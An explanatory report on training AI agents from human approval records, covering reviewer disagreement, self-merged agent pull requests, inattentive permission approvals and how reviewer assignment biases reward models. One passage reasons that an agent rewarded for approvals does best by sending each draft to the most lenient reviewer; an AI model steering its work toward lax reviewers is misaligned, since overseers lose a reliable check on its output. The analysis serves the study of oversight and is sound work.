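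The NeurIPS experiments resemble manager approvals most closely, because two groups independently accepted or rejected the same papers. Each decision combined the views of at least three reviewers and an area chair, who led their discussion, so individual reviewers would probably have disagreed more often. But reviewers had to judge qualities such as novelty and importance, while a refund policy settles many questions for managers, which would tend to reduce their disagreement. For 50 papers in 2021, authors replied only to the reviews of the better-scoring copy, which may have made the two decisions differ more often.

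### Pull requests written by agents

Coding agents now send large numbers of pull requests to public software projects. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project's code, either merges each request or closes it without merging. These decisions are public records of people approving or rejecting real agent work.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that six agents wrote to make software run faster, in 582 repositories. Maintainers had decided on 1,105 of them and merged 57%. All the changes date from before late October 2025, so today's much stronger agents may have a higher acceptance rate.

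The best predictor of a merge was the repository's past merge rate for agent pull requests. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of them merged 33% of the new changes, while those that had merged more than 90% merged 84%. The agent's own record in the repository also predicted merges. Agents new to a repository had 37% of their changes accepted, compared with 70% for agents with at least 20 earlier merges there. The type of inefficiency and the presence of tests made no clear difference, but merged changes deleted more old code relative to what they added.

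A repository may have a high merge rate because its maintainers are lenient, because its agents get easier tasks, or because its owner is good at instructing them. The owner may also be judging their own agent's output. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person using them, and that person performed 81%, 95% and 84% of the merges respectively. Only 28% of all merged pull requests had an approving review from an account other than the one that opened the request.

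Many of these approvals involved very little review. Qi and colleagues found 306 cases in which people merged their own agent's change. Of these merges, 209 took less than an hour, and nearly all of those had no written comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, took four minutes to merge a change meant to save some calculations for reuse. The code checked for a saved copy of the audio but never stored one, so it kept repeating the calculations.

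There is some evidence that merge decisions reflect quality when the changes compared come from the same repository. Qi and colleagues made 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected change from the same agent and repository, and had a language model choose the better change without telling it which had been merged. It chose the merged change in 33 pairs. It tended to choose changes that replaced existing code over ones that added new mechanisms, as the maintainers apparently did too.

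Rejections are harder to interpret. Of the 480 rejected changes, 61% came with no stated reason. In 37 cases, the agent Devin had closed its own request after a week without a response, so a human may not have decided to reject the change.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, studied agents' pull requests of all kinds, except those reviewed only by bots, and examined 353 rejections by hand. In 35.7% the agent had clearly failed, for example because its code broke a test. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons: the request duplicated another, someone had since solved the problem differently, or the discussion had stopped. The remaining 33.1% showed no reason. If engineers used all 353 as examples of bad work, they would have visible grounds for only a little over a third of them.

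An unexplained rejection can still be correct. Qi and colleagues tested 23 rejected changes whose authors had reported a measured improvement, and only 6 achieved at least half of that improvement. Maintainers had asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejection threads, so some of these rejections may have been right by accident. The researchers also tested 30 merged changes in a separate, stricter trial. Of these, 18 produced the promised improvement, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

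None of this measures how often two maintainers would disagree about the same change. The survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer. Its 239 respondents, all with experience of code review, answered questions about the same eight kinds of change, all of which had passed automated tests. The table lists six of them, with the share of respondents who said they were likely to accept the change without further explanation. The last column gives the probability that two respondents picked at random would answer differently, which is 2p(1 − p) if p is the share who would accept.

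| Kind of change | Accept if human-written | Accept if AI-written | Two reviewers differ on AI-written change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 44% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Reorganized code, same behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% | 32% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 21% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 10% |

Reviewers agree most about the riskiest work, which hardly any would accept without an explanation. They disagree most about routine additions such as tests. Similarly, all three managers at the refund desk might stop a draft offering $5,000 but disagree about an ordinary apology.

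The respondents were answering a questionnaire, and each may have pictured a different change. They also came from many projects with different rules, so the split might be narrower inside one company. Rahman and colleagues caution that the difference between answers about human and AI authors is probably exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned extra human explanation.

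### Approving without reading

Some people approve without making a judgment, a possibility the discussion so far has not considered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a piece of work.

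Most commands are harmless and a plan gives people more to object to, so the gap in approval rates doesn't prove that people ignore permission requests. An approval rate depends as much on the kind of request as on the person answering it. A manager who approved 97% of one queue and 61% of another could be applying the same standard to both.

Anthropic tested how much attention 1,053 paid testers paid to permission requests. While they worked on a coding task in a practice environment, the text of one request changed to an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

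These numbers call for some caution. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had got through 50 requests before seeing theirs may have been quick clickers from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

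Even so, the experiment shows how inattention can look like a difference in standards. Suppose two testers saw the same dangerous command and each had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing it. They would give different answers 23.5% of the time (2 × 0.136 × 0.864). The NeurIPS committees disagreed at almost exactly that rate in 2021, but for largely different reasons. The committees had read the papers and often defended their decisions afterwards, whereas the testers would presumably have agreed that the command was dangerous if they had read it carefully.

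The two causes also produce different patterns of decisions. Inattention mostly produces approvals, because pressing "approve" lets the work continue, while differing standards can produce extra approvals or extra rejections. Inattention should get worse as the queue gets longer, but a manager's standard normally shouldn't change. So if A approves 80% of the first ten drafts each morning and nearly all of the drafts after the fiftieth, A's overall approval rate of 90% isn't a reliable measure of how lenient A is. A company can check for this pattern if it follows AWS's advice to log the times of requests and responses.

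The most direct check is to ask A to reread drafts that A approved and C rejected. If A notices that a reply promises a refund the policy forbids, the original approval was an oversight. If A reads it carefully and still approves, A and C want different things. The NeurIPS survey was a version of this check, and respondents conceded in only 7% of the responses that the other committee had been right. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to change an opinion once they have formed it, so a second reading by the same manager probably misses some oversights.

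## What a disagreement between approvers can mean

If A rereads a draft carefully and still disagrees with C, the company needs to know why before it trains an agent on either verdict. One of them may be wrong about a fact or a rule. They may be responsible for different things, or the company may never have decided the question. An approval record without reasons shows one approval and one rejection in all three cases.

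### Three refund drafts

A customer returns a kettle 40 days after delivery, and the agent drafts a reply that offers a full refund. The retailer normally accepts returns for 30 days, but it allows 60 for December purchases like this one. A approves the draft. C has forgotten the December rule and rejects it. Anyone can confirm C's mistake by looking up the policy, so the company should correct C's verdict and train on the approval. If it kept both verdicts, the agent would get contradictory lessons about a clear rule. Extra reviewers help with this kind of disagreement. If each manager independently has a 10% chance of forgetting the rule, a majority of three will get it wrong only 2.8% of the time.

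Another customer writes that a heater scorched the carpet. The agent's draft reply offers a refund and apologizes for the damage "our faulty product" caused. A, who looks after customer care, approves it because it is kind and solves the problem. C, who is responsible for legal risk, rejects it because it admits fault before anyone has examined the heater. Both managers are doing their jobs properly, and changing either verdict would lose information the company needs. The company should store the verdicts as answers to two questions, whether the reply is good customer care (yes) and whether it is legally safe (no), and require a reply to pass both. The agent can then learn to apologize without admitting fault. A majority vote would work badly here because two managers from customer care would always outvote one from legal.

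A third customer, who has shopped at the retailer for ten years, wants to return a coat three days late. The policy lets managers make exceptions for good customers, but it doesn't define a good customer or limit how late a return can be. The draft grants the refund, and A approves it while C rejects it. Neither has made a mistake, and here they have the same duty. Adding reviewers would show which answer is more popular among managers, but the company hasn't decided which answer it wants. Whoever is in charge of the policy has to decide. Until then, engineers could leave these drafts out of the training data and have the agent pass such requests to a person.

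### Extension, evidence and authority

What a company should do with a verdict depends on why it asked for one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people whose judgments developers use to train a model.

- **Extension:** annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. If the designers think an annotator got something wrong, they can simply overrule it.
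- **Evidence:** annotators know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Designers who ignored them would be ignoring evidence.
- **Authority:** the judgment counts because of who made it. Annotators can settle a question even if it has no correct answer.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when choosing annotators, they used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement between the annotator and the researchers.

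Managers can have all three roles in one afternoon. When C applies the returns policy to the kettle, C is extending the company's judgment, and the company can overrule C for forgetting the December rule. When C warns about the heater, C is giving expert evidence about legal risk, and head office would be foolish to dismiss it just because the reply sounded nice. If the company lets managers decide about exceptions for good customers, their verdicts on the coat carry authority.

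Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority, but thinks a group of annotators might acquire it by being a random or representative sample of the public, if the designers consent. Managers can get authority more easily, because an organization can delegate some of its own to them, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But a manager's authority normally covers only the cases that reach that manager. If an agent answers the customers of managers A, B and C, training it on A's verdicts could let A set the rule for all of them. A's permission to make exceptions for A's own customers doesn't obviously extend that far.

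How to check the managers also depends on their role. A and C had a kappa of only 0.20 in the earlier example. That is a problem if both should be applying head office's policy, and it may be a problem if they are giving evidence about a fact. If the company has given them discretion, some disagreement is expected, and Coyne thinks agreement measures are inappropriate.

Some combinations of roles make no sense. If a company tells managers to use their own judgment but drops the ones who disagree with head office, it isn't really getting their own judgment. Coyne warns that this can also obscure who is responsible. If a customer complains, the company may say that its managers decided, although head office had kept control. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, but they can fit together when the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard. If head office only wants replies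 to comply with consumer law, it should choose reviewers who know the law, even if they rarely think like head office.

Annotators need to be told which role to play. OpenAI instructed its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that annotators could judge this by company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards, and suggests, without testing it, that such vagueness may partly explain why they often disagree. An "approve" button is even vaguer, since it gives the manager no particular question to answer.

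Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into separate questions and handling each in its own way. At the refund desk, whether the amount is correct would be a matter of evidence. Tone would mostly be a matter of extension, because a company has a right to choose how it talks to its customers, and exceptions could be a matter of authority. This takes more work than collecting one verdict per draft, and Coyne concedes that someone still has to decide what happens when the answers conflict.

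### One guideline or many opinions

Researchers can test how instructions affect agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own views to record the range of opinion, from prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply the same written guideline. They argue that dataset creators should choose one or the other. Otherwise the labels will be a mixture that neither describes people's opinions nor follows a consistent rule.

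In their experiment, 60 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers randomly divided the people into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
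| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. Those given the definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. Telling A, B and C to "follow the refund policy" may therefore achieve little if the policy is two sentences long. Refunds are less divisive than hate speech, though, so managers would probably agree more to begin with.

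Röttger and colleagues say that when everyone has the same guideline, a disagreement means either that someone applied it wrongly or that the guideline is inadequate. The kettle is an example of a wrongly applied guideline, and the coat is an example of an inadequate one. The heater is neither, because A and C are following different guidelines. To find out whether C applies the legal guideline correctly, the company would need to compare C's decisions with those of another manager who has the same duty.

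The refund agent has to send each customer one reply, so its final training data should be prescriptive. But a company can't write a guideline for a question it hasn't noticed, and a small round of descriptive labelling could help find such questions. If managers give their honest opinions on 50 drafts and split evenly over late returns from loyal customers, the policy probably needs another sentence. The managers' reasons would matter, since descriptive labels alone don't distinguish a real difference of opinion from a careless mistake. Even a long guideline will leave some questions to personal judgment. Röttger and colleagues mention that the guideline for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, was 300 pages long.

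### Are differences between raters bias?

Most of the estimates of supervisors' reliability in the previous section treat the part of a rating that other raters don't share as error. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether that is fair. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space, not rater bias*, describe the traditional view with a simple equation:

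rating = true performance + rater bias + random error

One view is that an employee has one true level of performance, so two raters who disagree can't both be right. Lance and colleagues defend an "ecological" view, in which people in different positions see different behavior. A graduate student may be a confident teacher, a helpful colleague and a quiet member of a seminar, so their student, colleague and professor could give three different ratings, all accurate.

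In one example, 520 managers each received ratings on three aspects of their work from a boss, a colleague, a subordinate and themselves. When two people rated the same aspect, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.18. When one person rated two different aspects, the average was 0.81. So the ratings depended much more on who gave them than on which aspect was being rated. The traditional explanation is that raters form a general impression of a manager and let it influence all their ratings. The ecological explanation is that a boss and a subordinate know different sides of the same manager.

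To decide between the explanations, researchers have checked whether each rater's distinctive view is related to anything outside the ratings, which it shouldn't be if it is pure bias. In a study of 261 US Air Force mechanics, Lance and others compared the distinctive views of supervisors, coworkers and the mechanics with measures such as mechanical aptitude and job knowledge. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, and chance would produce about one at most. A study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties had similar results. Among 440 participants in an executive MBA program, subordinates' distinctive view was most closely related to measures of leadership, and coworkers' to measures of interpersonal skill.

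These results make it hard to argue that the differences are only bias, but they don't show how much of each difference is information. They also concern people in different positions, so they are relevant to the heater, where A and C have different duties, but less so to managers who do the same job. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1998 study that attributed 72% of the variance in ratings to individual raters and argued that two colleagues were no more alike in their ratings than a boss and a colleague. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used two samples of over 2,000 managers, each with seven raters, and attributed an average of 58% of the variance to individual raters. If position explained most of the disagreement, these figures should have been much lower.

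Researchers also disagree about whether the correlation between two raters measures reliability. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, object that the correlation wrongly counts every systematic difference between raters as measurement error. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, reply that it does measure reliability, and that the objection would rule out using the standard measurement models for performance ratings. Lance and colleagues side with Murphy and DeShon, pointing out that the correlation counts an accurate observation as error if only one rater made it. For example, if only C noticed that the heater reply admitted fault, the correlation would count C's rejection as error.

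Whichever side of this argument is right, a low correlation between A and C means that a draft's training label depends heavily on who reviewed it. It doesn't mean that C's distinctive judgments are worthless. The company could test them as in the Air Force studies, by checking whether drafts sent on A's approval despite C's rejection led to more legal claims than drafts both had approved. This requires both managers to review the same drafts, because if C alone reviews a draft and rejects it, it never reaches a customer.

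### Majorities that contradict each other

Splitting verdicts into separate questions helps to explain disagreements, but it creates a problem when the company puts the answers back together. Suppose a draft should pass only if it is accurate and within policy, and the three managers judge it like this:

| | Accurate? | Within policy? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
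| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's judgments are consistent, but most managers think the draft is accurate, most think it is within policy, and most would reject it. Legal scholars first discussed this problem as it arises in courts with several judges, and philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

The company could let the majority decide each question separately, which is called a premise-based procedure, and pass the draft because it meets both requirements. Or it could count only the final verdicts, which is called a conclusion-based procedure, and reject the draft. The two procedures would give the agent opposite training signals from the same opinions. With more requirements, all three managers could reject a draft even though a majority thought it met each requirement. This would happen if A objected only to the draft's rudeness,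 B only to the policy and C only to the facts.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates how often this would happen. With two requirements and three managers, it happens when there is one manager with each of the three patterns in the table. If all four possible pairs of answers are equally likely and the managers judge independently, the probability is 6 × (1/4)³, or 9.4%. It rises to 21.6% with eleven managers, so adding managers can make the problem more common. A refund desk would probably have a lower rate, because most drafts are acceptable. If each manager independently had a 90% chance of calling a draft accurate and an 80% chance of calling it within policy, the rate for three managers would be 6.2%.

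List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. They considered any rule that turns individual answers into group answers and meets three conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual opinions (universal domain).
- It gives everyone's opinion the same weight (anonymity).
- It treats all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on people's answers to that question, in the same way every time (systematicity).

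No such rule can guarantee that the group answers every question without contradicting itself. The table proves this for three managers. Two accept "the draft is accurate", two accept "the draft is within policy", and two accept "the draft does not meet both requirements". Since the rule treats all managers alike and all questions alike, the group must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it must hold that the draft is inaccurate, that it breaks the policy, and that it meets both requirements, which is also a contradiction.

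List and Pettit's result leaves room for an organization to have a coherent standard. A written policy can be coherent, and so can each manager's opinions. But the company can't count votes the same way on every question and be sure of getting coherent answers to all of them, whatever the managers think. It has to give up one of the three conditions or leave some questions unanswered, and there are reasonable ways to do either.

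One way to avoid the dilemma is to rely on the managers' opinions having a simple pattern. If A is the most lenient on both questions, C is the strictest on both and B is in between, the majority always agrees with B, so it is consistent because B is. Differences in severity alone therefore can't produce the dilemma, which requires managers who object to different things, as B and C do in the table.

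Another is to require more than a majority. List and Pettit show that a group's answers to three linked questions can't conflict if each answer needs the support of more than two thirds of the group, which for three managers means all of them. But the draft in the table would then have no group answer to any question, and engineers would have no label to train on.

The company can also stop treating all questions equally and use the premise-based procedure, which decides the verdict from votes on the separate questions. If the managers' disagreements are honest mistakes about questions with right answers, the company can compare this procedure with the conclusion-based one, which counts final verdicts. Suppose that each manager independently judges each question correctly 80% of the time. The premise-based procedure would pass 80% of the drafts that meet both requirements, compared with 70%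 for the conclusion-based procedure. It would also pass 9% of the drafts that are accurate but break the policy, compared with 7%. Rabinowicz and Bovens, in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, find that the premise-based procedure is usually more reliable, but not always if the group cares only about reaching the right conclusion and not about its reasons.

Equal votes are hard to justify if the managers have different duties. Suppose B is responsible for checking facts and C for checking policy. B thinks the draft is accurate but breaks policy, and C thinks it is within policy but inaccurate. Both would reject it overall, but it passes because each approves the part they are responsible for. If their duties were swapped, the draft would fail both checks.

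Finally, the company can let one person decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem, by Franz Dietrich and List, that doesn't require equal weights. It assumes only that the group's answer to each question depends on people's answers to that question alone, and that the group accepts whatever everyone accepts. Under those conditions, for questions linked like these, the only rule that always gives complete and consistent answers is to copy the same person every time. If the company made B the final judge of every draft, it would have B's standard, which would be coherent but would include any mistakes B makes about the December rule.

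## How reviewer assignment shapes what the agent learns

If the company makes B the final judge of every draft, it chooses B's standard as the one the agent will learn. If it divides the drafts among several managers, the agent learns a weighted average of their standards. The reviewer assignment determines the weights, so the company is choosing them too, usually without noticing.

### The assignment-weighted average

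Suppose engineers train a model to predict whether a draft will pass, and they give it the draft but not the name of the manager who reviewed it. For each kind of draft x, the model produces an estimate q. If a share a of those drafts passed, the usual training loss is

loss = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals a. So the model learns the share of such drafts that passed, whoever reviewed them. That share is

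q(x) = Σⱼ P(j reviews x) × P(j approves x)

where the sum runs over all the approvers j. P(j approves x) reflects a manager's opinion of the work. P(j reviews x) comes from the assignment, and it affects the result just as much. Collecting more verdicts under the same assignment only brings the model closer to this average.

Say D and E disagree about length. D approves 90% of brief replies and 60% of detailed ones, while E approves 30% of brief replies and 80% of detailed ones. If D does a share d of the reviews, whatever the length of the reply, the approval rates are

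brief: 0.9d + 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.6d

detailed: 0.6d + 0.8(1 − d) = 0.8 − 0.2d

Brief replies pass more often than detailed ones only if d, D's share of the reviews, is above 62.5%. When D reviews four days a week and E reviews one, 78% of brief replies pass and 64% of detailed ones, so the agent learns to be brief. If E takes over one of D's days, 66% of brief replies pass and 68% of detailed ones, so the agent learns to go into detail. This preference is an assignment artifact, meaning that the agent learns it because of who reviewed what and would not have learned it under another assignment.

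How much the agent's behavior changes depends on the training method. If it writes equal numbers of brief and detailed replies and engineers fine-tune it on the approved ones, brief replies make up 55% of the training set when D works four days and 49% when D works three. With reinforcement learning, the same schedule change can switch the agent from always writing brief replies to always writing detailed ones, because it gets the most reward by always writing whichever kind is approved more often. Engineers usually limit this with a penalty that keeps the agent close to its original behavior.

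A manager's own approval rate may also depend on the schedule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged stress may come to prefer different answers, and that a reward model then learns an average over the raters' states of mind. If those states vary at random around a normal one, their effects shrink as labels accumulate. If stressful conditions persist, the effects remain, even when the raters work independently. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but offers no direct evidence for it. If it's right, the refund desk's rota influences the agent through both who reviews a draft and how worn out that person is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that preference datasets don't reliably identify raters and often lack detailed logs of who received which task. Without both kinds of record, nobody can work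 out how much the assignment contributed.

### Pairs that cross approvers

Engineers can make the problem worse by turning single verdicts into preference pairs. Two equally good drafts might go to different reviewers, one to A, who approves 90% of drafts, and the other to C, who approves 50%. The pair is usable only if one draft passes and the other fails. A approves and C rejects in 45% of cases (0.9 × 0.5), while A rejects and C approves in 5% (0.1 × 0.5), so nine in ten usable pairs favor the draft that A reviewed.

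A Bradley–Terry reward model would give A's draft a lead of 2.2 points, because that lead corresponds to a 90% chance of winning. More generally, the lead equals the difference between the two managers' log-odds of approval, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the reward includes the whole difference in their severity.

If A's drafts are assigned at random, A's leniency isn't correlated with any feature of the drafts, and the error only makes the labels noisier. But suppose the agent can answer a customer by email or by letter, and A reviews the emails while C reviews the letters. Nine in ten pairs then favor email, so the reward model learns to score emails higher and the agent stops sending letters.

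Something similar happened in a chat product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models that the product's developers trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The ratio of positive to negative votes varied considerably between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict votes by recognizing the activity, without assessing the quality of the reply. Because of this and similar biases, the developers decided not to use these models as the direct reward in reinforcement learning and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. The differences in votes may have come from the activities as well as from the people voting, but a model can use the shortcut in either case.

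Researchers commonly build pairs from separate votes. *Lean Finder* (2025), which describes a search engine for mathematical statements, pairs every statement that users upvoted for a query with every one they downvoted. That is reasonable if the same user cast both votes, but applying the method to the refund desk's record would pair A's approvals with C's rejections. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), students rated memory aids for vocabulary. Each student rated only one of the two aids for a word, and the aid with the higher average rating became the preferred one. Differences between strict and lenient students should even out when many students rate each aid, but may not when only a few do. A Hugging Face dataset of Reddit comments also turns vote scores into pairs, and its creators had to account for when people posted, because earlier comments collect more votes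 just by being visible for longer.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, analyze people who agree on the ranking of items and differ only in their threshold for approval, as A and C may do. A person's ratings put two items in order only if that person's threshold falls between them. Three managers who each judged every draft could therefore sort them into at most four groups, however many drafts there were. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of n items takes a number of raters that grows with n². Direct comparisons are far more efficient, because anyone can compare two items, and a full ranking takes a number of comparisons that grows only with n log n.

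The model also implies that some pairs across managers are much more reliable than others. C has a higher standard than A, so a draft C approved must be better than one A rejected. If A approved one draft and C rejected the other, either could be better, and these pairs make up nine-tenths of the usable ones. If the drafts' quality is spread evenly and they are assigned at random, the draft A approved is better about 82% of the time. But when A reviews the email and C reviews the letters, the remaining mistakes all favor email.

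Engineers can avoid this by pairing only drafts that the same manager reviewed, which cancels out differences in severity. But this changes how much influence each manager has. Because A approves nearly everything, two drafts reviewed by A form a usable pair only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for C. C's taste would therefore have almost three times as much weight as A's. If engineers instead fine-tune only on approved drafts, A has the most influence.

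Comparisons by one person also have problems. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a model for predicting people's scores for single answers explained only about 5% of the variation. This was probably partly because some people tended to give high scores and others low ones, and because people rarely changed their score within a session. The researchers then asked people to compare each answer with the previous one, and 70% of these comparisons favored the current answer.

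Training methods that don't require pairs avoid the mismatched comparisons but not the weighted average. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) requires only a request, a reply and a label of true or false, which is what an approval record contains. But if A reviews the emails and C reviews the letters, 90% of the emails would be labeled "true" and only 50% of the letters.

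### Who gets which draft

The table shows what happens to D's and E's verdicts under several assignments. The managers and the replies are the same throughout.

| Assignment | Brief replies approved | Detailed replies approved |
|---|---|---|
| Random, half to each manager | 60% | 70% |
| Whoever is available, with D on duty four days in five | 78% | 64% |
| By department: D gets brief replies, E gets detailed ones | 90% | 80% |
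| By department: E gets brief replies, D gets detailed ones | 30% | 60% |
| The agent or requester picks the likelier approver | 90% | 80% |

Assignment by department is the most natural choice, and it can teach the agent to favor either brief or detailed replies. If D runs the chat team, where replies are brief, and E runs the letters team, where they are detailed, brief replies are approved more often. If D and E swap teams, detailed replies are approved more often. Companies have good reasons to assign work this way. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, reports that toxic and controversial prompts went only to annotators from the research institute NASK, who had extra training in ethics and safety, while outside annotators handled only neutral prompts. As a result, we can't tell from the data whether NASK's annotators were stricter than the others or just had harder material.

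Sending each draft to whoever is available is close to random assignment if a draft's arrival time is unrelated to its content. The US patent office sends each application to a group of specialists. Some groups then give it to the first examiner who is free, while others assign it by the last digit of its serial number. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) treats the choice of examiner as effectively random within a group and year. Assignment at the refund desk could easily be less random. If C works weekends and customers send their angriest messages on Sundays, C will look harsh and angry customers will look impossible to please. And if unanswered requests pass to someone else, as in the AWS design, the awkward drafts that everyone puts off may pile up with one person.

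If the agent can choose its own reviewer, q(x) becomes the highest approval rate among the managers rather than an average, because an agent rewarded for approvals does best by sending each draft to the manager most likely to approve it. A person who wants the agent's work to go through has the same incentive, and Qi and colleagues found that many developers merge their own agent's pull requests. In the table, free choice gives the same approval rates as one of the department rules, so telling the two apart would require a log of why each draft went to each manager.

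Random assignment makes P(j reviews x) the same for every kind of work. If A and C each get a random half of the email and a random half of the letters, email and letters both pass 70% of the time, and the agent has no reason to prefer email. This removes confounding, where two things appear related because a third affects both. Under the department rule, the choice between email and letters determined the manager and the manager determined the verdict, so email seemed better.

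Random assignment leaves open how much each manager should count. If D is on duty four days in five, D's standard still has a weight of 80% and the agent still learns to be brief. That may be acceptable if D and E are both trying to apply head office's policy, but it is harder to defend if their verdicts carry authority of their own. Coyne ties that kind of authority to being a representative sample, and working more days than E doesn't make D representative.

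A company that keeps approvers' names can choose its own weights instead of using the rota's. To give D and E equal influence, it would multiply each of D's verdicts by 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and each of E's by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. Detailed replies would then lead, 70% to 60%, without any new reviews. Each of E's verdicts, including any careless mistake, would count four times as much as one of D's. If E had done only 1% of the reviews, the multiplier for E's verdicts would be 50, and the result would depend on a handful of drafts.

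### Confounding and overlap

Reweighting works only if each approver has some chance of judging each kind of work, a condition called overlap. If C never reviews replies about damaged parcels, the record contains no verdicts from C on those replies to reweight.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much this matters for reward models. They focus on chat users, who often judge answers to their own prompts. Doctors, for example, ask specialized questions and also like answers full of jargon. A model that learns from their choices has no evidence of what other people asking the same questions would want.

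Their main experiment uses a public dataset of paired answers that Anthropic researchers released in 2022. In one part, people asked for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was less harmful. Another team later added artificial labels so that every pair had a verdict on both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary which objective was assigned to each pair. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In the first set, the objective matched the type of request 50% of the time, as it would under random assignment. The share rose in steps to 100%, where there was no overlap because each objective applied only to its own type of request.

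They trained three kinds of reward model on each set. They gave all three the objective each verdict came from, but not the type of request it concerned.

- The base model received the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The multihead model first summarized the text in a way that didn't depend on the objective, and then passed the summary to one of two separate scoring parts, one for each objective.
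- The adversarial model had the same design plus an extra network that tried to guess the objective from the summary. Training rewarded summaries that made guessing hard, to discourage the model from relying on the type of request.

The researchers tested the models on new comparisons, some matched and some mismatched (for example, a request for help judged for harmlessness). Random guessing would be right half the time.

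| Matched share in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

Without overlap, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched comparisons, with the better designs doing slightly worse than the base model. The better designs helped once there was some overlap. When 10% of the training comparisons were mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half of what it would have gained from full randomization. The base model made only about a fifth of its possible gain. A company that wants C to handle most late returns could therefore benefit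 from sending even a tenth of them to someone else, provided its engineers also use a suitable model.

In the last column, accuracy on matched comparisons was highest where overlap was lowest. If the retailer tested its reward model only on drafts that had gone to their usual managers, the model would score highest when it had learned the least about how those managers would judge other drafts.

The study differs from a refund desk in three ways. Its artificial labels came from a model rather than from people. Its two objectives can conflict sharply, while managers at one company presumably have more in common. Its reward models also received the objective behind each verdict, whereas an approval record might not include even the manager's name. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that real objectives are usually hidden, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. They didn't train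 an agent with these reward models, but they varied only the assignment, so their study is the most direct evidence available that assignment alone can change what a reward model learns.

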